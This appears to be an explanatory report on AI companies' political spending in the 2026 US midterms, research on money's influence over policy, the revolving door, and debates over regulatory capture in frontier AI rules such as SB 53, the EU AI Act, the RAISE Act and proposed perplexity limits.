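Among close races in November, the AI groups spent the most on South Carolina's Senate race. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million there, by Stan's count, to elect the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The amounts below come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) and exclude crypto money. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative pro-AI group, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger regulation.

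| Race | Group | What it paid for | Did its side win in November? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | No |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques, in the primary | No |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 for Susan Collins | No |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout | Yes |
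| Colorado, 8th district | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Yes |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, in the primary | No |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, in the primary | Yes |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson | No |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $81,000 for Roger Marshall | No |

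Every candidate named in the table is a Republican. Democrats won all of these races, including South Carolina, except Nebraska, where the challenger was an independent. Groups that backed a Republican nearly always lost and groups that attacked one won, whichever side of the AI debate they were on. The swing toward Democrats explains this pattern better than anything the AI groups did. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

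The polling is harder to interpret. In one poll cited in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more of them named other issues, such as the cost of living and government corruption. Voters were clearer when they voted on data centres directly, deciding against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

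In super PAC spending, groups that wanted more regulation had spent $44.4 million by November 6 and their opponents $27.9 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Critics of the industry tend to overestimate its side's share of the money. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Gage's total of $72.3 million is lower than White's because it comes from a different tracker. It includes spending by critics of the industry, so "AI money" in these counts means money spent over AI policy, whether or not it comes from AI companies.

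### Why a high win rate proves little

Super PACs often advertise how many of their candidates won, but a committee can have a high win rate without changing any votes if it mostly backs likely winners. Suppose it backs 90 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and 10 who each have a 50 percent chance. Even if its spending has no effect, about 90 of the 100 will win on average.

Fairshake, the largest crypto network, claimed that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or roughly 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) divided the races by how close they had looked beforehand. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races, where tossing a coin would have picked about nine winners. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost. The largest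 part was in Ohio, where crypto groups spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won.

Across the two industries, White counted 105 contests whose outcome was never in doubt and 44 competitive ones. The safe contests were 61 percent of the races but received 18 percent of the money, while the competitive ones received 72 percent. Crypto spending dominates these figures, since the Ohio race alone accounts for about a quarter of the money.

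The AI networks behaved differently in November. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, because they had spent most of it in primaries and then avoided close races, which also makes their records hard to judge. CNBC reported that, at one point after the New York primary, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face the voters. Public First had backed the winner in 10 of 11 races. Interpreting these figures would require knowing each candidate's chances before the money arrived.

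The candidate who spends the most usually wins, but this doesn't show that spending wins votes, because donors prefer candidates who already look strong. "The money followed the polling," Christopher Lee, a former regional political director for House Democrats' campaign arm, told Fortune (2026). To separate the effect of spending from the strength of the candidates, a 1994 study by the economist Steven Levitt examined House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. A candidate's talent and appeal change little between such races, so any effect of a change in spending should be visible in the vote. Levitt found that spending had an extremely small effect, regardless of which candidate spent the money.

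White thinks that money given to sure winners rewards or buys loyalty, and a member of Congress from a safe seat may serve for decades. Judging whether it works requires looking at policy rather than election results.

### Whether money buys policy

Political scientists have looked for decades for evidence that companies' money buys policy and found the effect hard to detect, although Campaign Legal Center writes that companies tend to get the policies they "bought and paid for". Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, reviewed about 40 studies of political action committees' donations and votes in Congress. In about three out of four cases, donations had no statistically significant effect or one in the wrong direction. The researchers also asked why, if policy is for sale, companies give so little compared with what government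 decisions are worth to them. The same question applies to AI companies. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, which was about 16 minutes' revenue at the pace of sales it had reached in July.

Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, followed 98 lobbying issues in Washington and found little connection between which side had more resources and which side won. On most issues policy did not change, because both sides had well-funded groups and blocking a bill is easier than passing one. The difficulty of passing bills helps AI companies that want no new federal safety law, but it hinders Leading the Future's other aim, a federal law that overrides state laws, because Congress would have to pass it.

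In an experiment by Kalla and Broockman (2016), a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with members of the group who had donated to campaigns. Each office was randomly assigned to be told either that the visitors were donors or only that they were local constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. The experiment shows that donations buy access, but it didn't test whether the meetings changed anyone's vote.

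Gilens and Page (2014) compared 1,779 policy proposals with the preferences of ordinary citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups. They concluded that affluent people and organised business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had little or none. Critics replied that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about nine in ten of those proposals, and that the affluent prevailed only slightly more than half the time when the two disagreed. This criticism concerns the affluent more than business groups, so it does little to weaken the finding about business influence.

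Lobbying can be a good investment even when its effect is too small for most studies to detect. Kang (2016) studied energy companies' lobbying in the Congress of 2007–2008 and estimated that it had a very small effect on whether a policy passed but earned an average return of over 130 percent. Such a small effect can be profitable because so much money is at stake. Suppose a rule would cost an AI company $1 billion, and $2 million of lobbying reduces the rule's chance of passing by half a percentage point. The company saves $5 million on average, a profit of $3 million. The lobbying would change whether the rule passed only once in 200 times, so an observer would rarely see any effect.

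#### Influence without spending

Studies that compare spending with votes may also miss influence gained through threats. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models an interest group that can reward a politician or threaten to fund an opponent. If the threat works, the group never has to carry it out, so no money appears in the records.

A senator considering sponsoring an AI safety bill might expect an 80 percent chance of re-election. If a super PAC with $100 million makes it known that it opposes such bills, she might estimate that a campaign against her would lower her chances to 75 percent. If she cares less about the bill than about those five percentage points, she will drop it. The super PAC will have spent nothing, and can use the same $100 million to threaten every other senator.

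Chamon and Kaplan's model also predicts that groups with a narrow interest will give mainly to candidates who will win easily, which fits the AI and crypto groups' many small gifts to safe candidates. In a related argument before the vote in the Bores race, White said that one junior member of Congress would hardly change AI law, but that the winning side could use the result to threaten other candidates.

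Crypto offers the clearest example of such a threat. The industry spent $40 million against Brown, who lost his Senate seat in 2024. Fairshake claimed credit afterwards, and the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". For AI, the evidence that fear has changed lawmakers' behaviour is still mainly the judgement of observers. Stronger evidence would be a sponsor withdrawing a bill after a super PAC announced its plans, or members in close seats starting to act differently from members in safe seats who had held similar views.

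The November defeats weaken the threat if lawmakers see them as proof that the money doesn't work. In the example, the senator might now expect to lose one percentage point to a hostile campaign rather than five, and sponsor the bill. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely. But a member who won by half a percentage point may fear even a small effect. Leading the Future also still has just over $20 million, its donors can easily give more, and a Democratic wave is a poor test of what its money could do in a closer year.

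### The revolving door

US law restricts some of what officials may do after they leave government. Former officials may never represent a company on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they handled personally and substantially in government. Senior officials generally can't lobby their old agency for a year, and senators can't lobby Congress for two. But these rules allow former officials to join a company immediately and advise its lobbyists behind the scenes.

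Michael Kratsios was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, then a managing director of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and sells AI services to the US military. He returned to government in 2025 as director of the White House's science and technology office. Sriram Krishnan left Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI policy several months before the firm helped launch Leading the Future. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 while remaining at his investment firm, under waivers of the conflict-of-interest rules.

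Former government officials have also joined AI companies. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly joined Anthropic in 2025 after serving as the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested companies' models by voluntary agreement. In June 2025, the US Army made senior executives of Meta, OpenAI and Palantir part-time officers so that they could advise it while keeping their company jobs.

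A former employee may bring the company's views into government, and an official who hopes for a job at a company may treat it leniently. None of these moves proves that anyone did a company a favour. Testing whether officials favour future employers would require comparing many similar decisions, some by officials who later joined the firms they had judged and some by officials who did not.

Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, compared how US patent examiners treated the firms that later hired them with how they treated other firms. In an invented example, an examiner approves 80 percent of applications from her future employer and 70 percent of everyone else's. The employer could simply be filing better applications. But if her colleagues approve only 70 percent of that employer's applications, the quality of the applications can't explain the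 gap.

Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when those firms were hiring. The patents were of lower quality, judging by citations from later patents. This comes much closer to demonstrating capture than a list of job changes, because it shows both a harm to the public and a plausible cause, the firms' hiring.

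But the prospect of a private job can also make officials stricter. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers who had brought accounting cases for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator. Those who later joined law firms that defend companies had generally been tougher than their colleagues, apparently because toughness demonstrated their skill. There was some sign of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. Winning a hard case makes a lawyer more valuable to the next defendant, whereas an examiner gains no such reputation by being tough. AI officials could face either incentive, since a company may want to hire the model tester who found a dangerous flaw or the official who kept a new rule mild.

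Former officials also sell their connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the revenue they generated fell by 24 percent on average. Their knowledge of the issues had not changed, so clients had evidently been paying for access to the senator as well as for expertise.

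## Regulation that could shut out competitors

A company can gain from a new rule if complying costs its competitors more than it costs the company. Critics think this is why some of the leading AI developers keep asking governments for regulation.

### How a rule can protect established firms

Many compliance costs do not depend on a firm's size. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to run safety tests, hire an auditor and file reports, at a cost of $10 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a firm with $20 billion in annual sales, but 20 percent for a firm with $50 million, which may be more than the smaller firm's profit. If the small firm closes and its customers move to the large one, the large firm gains up to $50 million in annual sales, compared with the $10 million it spends on compliance.

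A licensing requirement can cause delay as well as expense. A start-up with $60 million in the bank that spends $5 million a month can last a year without income. If it must wait six months for approval before selling its first model, it spends half its money waiting. An established developer can keep selling its older models in the meantime.

Liability law can have a similar effect. A court judgment of $100 million would bankrupt the small firm but cost the large one 0.5 percent of a year's revenue. But a firm can't pay out more than it owns, so a small firm may take less care than a large one to avoid a huge judgment.

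The most direct barrier would be a limit on how capable models may be, set below what the leaders have already built. If a law banned training any model better than today's third-best but let companies keep selling existing models, the two leaders would own products that nobody else could legally make. A limit set above every existing model would at first help competitors, because the leaders would reach it soonest and have to wait while others caught up.

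### Exemptions and thresholds

Lawmakers can reverse the effect of a fixed cost by exempting small firms. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Applied to the invented $10 million duty, an exemption at that level would work like this:

| Firm's yearly revenue | Cost without an exemption | Cost with an exemption below $500 million |
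|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.05% of revenue | 0.05% of revenue |
| $600 million | 1.7% of revenue | 1.7% of revenue |
| $50 million | 20% of revenue | nothing |

The smallest firm now has a slight cost advantage over the largest. The mid-sized firm does worst, because it pays 33 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest firm does and also competes with firms that pay nothing.

A compute threshold exempts models trained with less than a set amount of computing power, regardless of the size of the firm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that a fixed threshold based on today's frontier models will later cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. If a training run at the threshold costs $100 million today, and chips become 30 percent more cost-effective each year, the same run will cost about $27 million in five years, and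 many more companies could afford to train models above the threshold.

SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, which may exclude some of the leading companies' models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10^26 operations to train, and many far less. The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reported that these included models that had advanced the frontier. A threshold like this could cover a competitor's less efficient model but miss the better model the competitor was trying to match.

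The *Framework* adds that earlier thresholds missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from training done after the main run. It recommends regulating frontier firms instead of individual models, and covering the models those firms use only internally. That would make it harder for a leading firm to escape regulation by becoming more efficient, though lawmakers would still have to decide which firms qualify as frontier.

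### What happened after Europe's data-protection law

The closest case that has been measured is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, which took effect in May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside suppliers they used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the big ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. Companies owned by Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase.

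The overall change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators examined most closely. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert et al., 2022) studied about 110,000 websites over 18 months and also found more concentration. Most suppliers lost business, but Google lost relatively less and increased its market share in advertising and analytics.

Small app producers seem to have suffered as well. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and estimated that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. The study did not put a value on the privacy users gained, so it can't show whether the public lost overall.

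These findings also do not show regulatory capture. Large American technology companies had lobbied to soften the GDPR, and some of them gained ground on smaller rivals anyway.

The GDPR evidence only partly applies to frontier AI. Most of the GDPR's duties apply to small firms as well as large ones, whereas SB 53 exempts small firms from its heaviest duties. Training a frontier model also costs far more than complying with regulation. For a developer that spends $6 billion a year on research and training, a duty that costs $10 million to meet adds less than 0.2 percent. A company that can't afford the duty could not have built a frontier model. The risk of being shut out is greater for firms that build cheaper models or adapt other companies' models, if a law covers them.

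The customers' behaviour may carry over better to AI. A website shares legal responsibility for what its suppliers do with visitors' data, which gives it a reason to prefer a large, well-known supplier. A bank or hospital that was legally responsible for the AI models it used might make the same choice, even if the law placed no direct duties on small developers.

### The dispute over motives

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and withdraw licences from developers that broke safety standards. OpenAI was then the clear leader, so many people suspected that he wanted to keep competitors out. Altman also told the senators that new laws should not stop smaller companies, researchers and open-source projects from innovating.

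By May 2025 Sam Altman had changed his mind, and told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before AI models are released would be disastrous. OpenAI had more serious competitors by then, including DeepSeek, so if he had wanted licences mainly to keep competitors out, he should have wanted them more than in 2023. But Washington had also turned against regulation under Trump, and a company may drop a self-serving proposal because it has no chance of passing.

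In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought hurt start-ups. Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53's exemption for firms with less than $500 million in revenue, and had proposed an early version of it. This answers the charge about small start-ups fairly well, but it does less to address the effect on firms just above the threshold, or the possibility that customers will favour the biggest AI suppliers.

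Sacks has made several versions of the charge since. In July 2026, when he had left his White House post but still helped lead the president's council of science advisers, he argued that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" from open models (ChinaTechNews.com, *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). In September, after Amodei called for slower AI development and Altman backed him, Sacks told their companies to slow down on their own. He wrote that they should stop seeking a waiver of competition law "so you can form a cartel" and stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026).

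His argument makes some economic sense. The established developer in the earlier pricing example spends $60 per customer on research and training and makes $10 in profit. If all the leading companies agreed to halve their spending on new models and kept their prices the same, its profit would rise to $40 per customer, and people would wait longer for better products. The agreement would hold only if no outsider could catch up, and a licence requirement would help prevent that.

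However, a slowdown could also be very expensive for the companies. Anthropic has to pay for the computing it has committed to even if it trains fewer models, and it needs rapid growth to afford it. Doescher (2026) draws a different conclusion from this need for revenue, arguing in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that unless Anthropic's sales keep accelerating, it needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly". Both conclusions could be true, because a company in that position would want its rivals to slow down more than it did.

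#### The November 2026 outline

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. The government could also block training or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks again called the plan regulatory capture.

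The companies answer that such duties would fall on them first. Only frontier developers have models strong enough for the speed limit to matter. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up half to three-quarters of the four-month lead that the best closed models had over open-weight ones in early 2026, if it delayed the leader by its full length and competitors did not have to wait. The actual loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

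Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of the proposed wait, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). If Anthropic wanted only to impose its existing practice on others, it would ask for 14 days. The proposed wait is four to six times as long, so it would burden Anthropic too.

Amodei's critics can also point to his own stated belief that Anthropic makes the industry safer partly by setting an example that others follow, and that this works better when Anthropic is ahead. Someone who sincerely held this view could come to see the company's lead as part of the public interest, and would then find it hard to notice when a proposal served only the company. Amodei himself warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye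 oversight*.

Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, agrees that large AI companies shape regulation to their advantage but objects to calling this "capture". The term usually describes an industry taking over a regulator that at first served the public. Carney argues that no takeover is necessary in AI because big business is "the father of the regulations". Anthropic's role in drafting SB 53's exemption partly supports his argument, though that exemption helps small firms.

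The difference matters little under the two-part test, because a law that companies wrote for themselves would count as capture if it left the public worse off. Carney's description is also premature at the federal level, where Congress has not passed any of the three main frontier AI bills before it. Even some supporters of regulation are suspicious of company-written rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants AI regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

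Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He would rely instead on product liability and market pressure. But courts can award damages only after someone has suffered harm, which is little use against an accident large enough to bankrupt the company responsible. Sacks's investment firm backs start-ups, so his motives are as open to question as Amodei's.

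### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a different kind of limit, based on how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then:

pretraining loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^(pretraining loss)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set the lowest perplexity that companies' models could have.

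In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to common limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to go further. He published OpenAI's figures and acknowledged that they would help competitors see where the company stood. Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its strongest models in September "at a real competitive cost".

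In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Unless the level is specified, nobody can tell whether the limit would stop the leading companies first or protect their existing lead.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but described three problems with using loss as a limit. One is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o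 and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also thinks that a company could easily cheat by making a model's loss look worse without making the model less useful. Suppose a company trains a model with a perplexity of 4 to give a probability of one in a million to a kind of token that makes up 1 percent of the text. The model's perplexity rises to about 4.5, though its other predictions are as good as before. His third objection is that companies under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways.

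That shift would affect competition as well as safety. A company with a strong base model and many ready-made training tasks could keep improving below the limit, while a newcomer would have to build both. Anthropic has thousands of such tasks and might do well under the limit Kaplan criticises, so his objections don't obviously serve his employer, although outsiders know too little about each company's strengths to be sure.

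Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, are more favourable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, but consider it weaker than other ways of slowing development. They worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held and use them all at once when it was lifted. Companies with the largest research staffs would probably have the most unused methods.

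### Telling a safety proposal from a protective one

The terms of a proposed regulation are easier to judge than the motives of the chief executive proposing it, which nobody can know for certain, and even a sincere proposal can harm competition. An exemption for small firms makes it less likely that the proposal is meant to shut out competitors, provided that the exemption threshold rises as computing becomes cheaper and medium-sized firms are not left with most of the burden. A limit that the proposer would reach before anyone else also makes this less likely. Permission for the proposer to keep selling models that rivals may no longer build would suggest an intent to shut them out.

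A rule's cost to its proposer should be counted net of what the proposer gets in return. An audit costs a leading developer very little, and if passing one also protects it from lawsuits, the developer may gain overall. The *Framework* would give certified developers this protection when customers misuse their models. To limit the danger, it would make certification voluntary and let several private certifiers compete, but a firm that could not afford certification would still face lawsuits that its certified rivals would not.

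Who controls the measurement matters as much as where the limit is set. Kaplan would use other measures alongside loss, including overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These may measure danger better than perplexity does, but if Anthropic's own score became the legal standard, Anthropic would be assessing its competitors. An outside body would have to choose and run the tests, and be free to set a limit that the leading companies disliked.

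Support from other leading companies is weak evidence that a company's call for regulation is sincere, because a barrier to entry at the frontier would protect all of them. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei's ideas were poorly received outside Anthropic, yet the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for limits at about the same time. Support from a smaller developer that would have to obey the rule, or from experts whom the companies do not pay, would be more convincing. The perplexity limit has support of this kind. The AI Futures Project gave it qualified approval, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), called perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. Neither endorsed letting the companies choose the number.

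## Weakened, voluntary and pre-empted regulation

AI companies can also gain from weak rules, an outcome that Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Comparing a draft law with the version that passed cannot establish such capture on its own, because the result depends on which draft is used and legislatures also weaken bills for reasons unrelated to lobbying.

### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

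The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI by its uses. It put strict duties on systems for purposes such as hiring or credit scoring but had no specific rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added such rules in its June 2023 text, which would have required the developer of any general-purpose model to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy before selling it.

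Companies wanted lighter regulation. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that its model GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk, Time magazine reported the following year. In autumn 2023 the resistance came mainly from European developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which argued that duties on models would stop them from catching up with American rivals. Mistral had unusually good access to the French government because Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised the company and owned shares in it. That November France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding duties with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first.

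The negotiators' compromise in December 2023 kept binding duties. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright and summarise their training data, with some exemptions for open models. If a model took more than 10^25 operations to train, its developer must also test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The compromise is narrower than the Parliament's text, because the risk duties cover only the largest models, but stricter than the Commission's first draft, which had no such duties. The three governments also had their own reason to resist, because they wanted European companies that could compete with American ones. Mistral may have persuaded French officials, or it may only have supplied arguments for a policy they already favoured.

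The Act left the details to a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Their third draft, in March 2025, made it optional for companies to assess some risks, such as large-scale discrimination. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that developers had attended workshops with the drafters that were closed to other participants. The drafters may also have thought that discrimination is easier to judge in a particular use, such as hiring, than in a model. The final code, published in July 2025, kept substantial safety duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, though it still has to obey the Act.

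That same month more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties on high-risk uses by up to 16 months. It said the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready, which was true. The US government was also pressing for weaker rules. The duties on general-purpose models had already taken effect in August 2025.

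### California's two bills

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to keep the ability to shut them down and to test whether the models could cause a catastrophe. Developers would have had to certify compliance to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. The attorney general could have sued a careless developer before anyone suffered harm.

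In July Anthropic asked legislators to drop the new agency and to concentrate penalties on developers whose models caused a disaster. In August legislators removed the agency and the perjury clause, and sharply limited lawsuits brought before any harm occurred. Wiener said the changes addressed Anthropic's main concerns, which makes this the clearest link in any of these cases between a company's request and a change to the text. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

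Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Lobbying may have swayed him, but the opponents also included Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and several academics, and Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills at about the same time. He may also have worried that AI companies would leave the state, which is hard to classify as industry influence because a governor can have that worry without being lobbied.

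Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. A July version would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Industry groups objected to parts of the bill, and OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had joined certain federal or European arrangements. Legislators dropped the audits in early September, Anthropic endorsed the bill a few days later, and Newsom signed it at the end of the month. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It allows fines of up to $1 million per violation but does not give the state power to stop a release.

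Wiener needed Governor Newsom's signature, and Newsom had vetoed his previous bill. That may explain the milder approach just as well as lobbying does. A group of academics whom Newsom had asked for advice also recommended a law based on transparency. But they favoured outside evaluation of models, so their advice does not explain why the audits were dropped.

### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act passed New York's legislature in June 2025. It would have prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Violations would have carried fines of up to $10 million for the first and $30 million for later ones.

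Technology trade groups urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future announced a campaign against Alex Bores, its sponsor in the Assembly. Hochul proposed replacing much of the bill's text with language from California's law. She signed the bill in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept some stricter terms. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

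The loss of the ban probably matters more than the cut in fines. Anthropic would take in $30 million in a little over three hours at the sales pace it reported for October 2026. The ban would have let the state go to court over a dangerous release instead of waiting for an incident report.

Hochul had a reason besides the lobbying to align her state's rules with another large state's. Nearly identical rules are easier for companies to follow and harder for opponents to call a patchwork. That mattered because, about a week before she signed, President Trump had ordered a federal campaign against state AI laws.

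### The attempts to override state laws

Federal preemption can benefit companies by replacing many state rules with one national rule, or by removing the state rules without replacing them.

The first serious attempt to pre-empt state AI laws without a federal safety law to replace them came in May 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of these laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta lobbied for the moratorium, while Dario Amodei publicly opposed it. Senators tried to save it by tying it to federal broadband money and then by shortening it, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups had all objected, so the vote reflected much more than concern about frontier models.

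*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican leaders were circulating new preemption language by November. When Congress did not act, Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones, and agencies to consider withholding some funds from states that kept them. The order cannot override state laws by itself, because only Congress or the courts can do that, but it could discourage states from passing laws they would have to defend.

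Over the following year, preemption in Congress became steadily milder:

- In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described. The override would have lasted three years instead of ten, and it covered state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).
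- In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would have set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that varied by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
- In December Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that leaves stronger state laws in force. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

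None of this has become law. Eleven AI bills got through House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state AI laws to survive the Democrats' midterm victory, though the new Congress could add a federal standard.

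### The White House accord

While Congress was stalled, the administration dealt directly with the companies. An executive order of June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) made it policy to promote AI security "by working collaboratively with the private sector". In August the White House invited the companies to review its new safety framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026).

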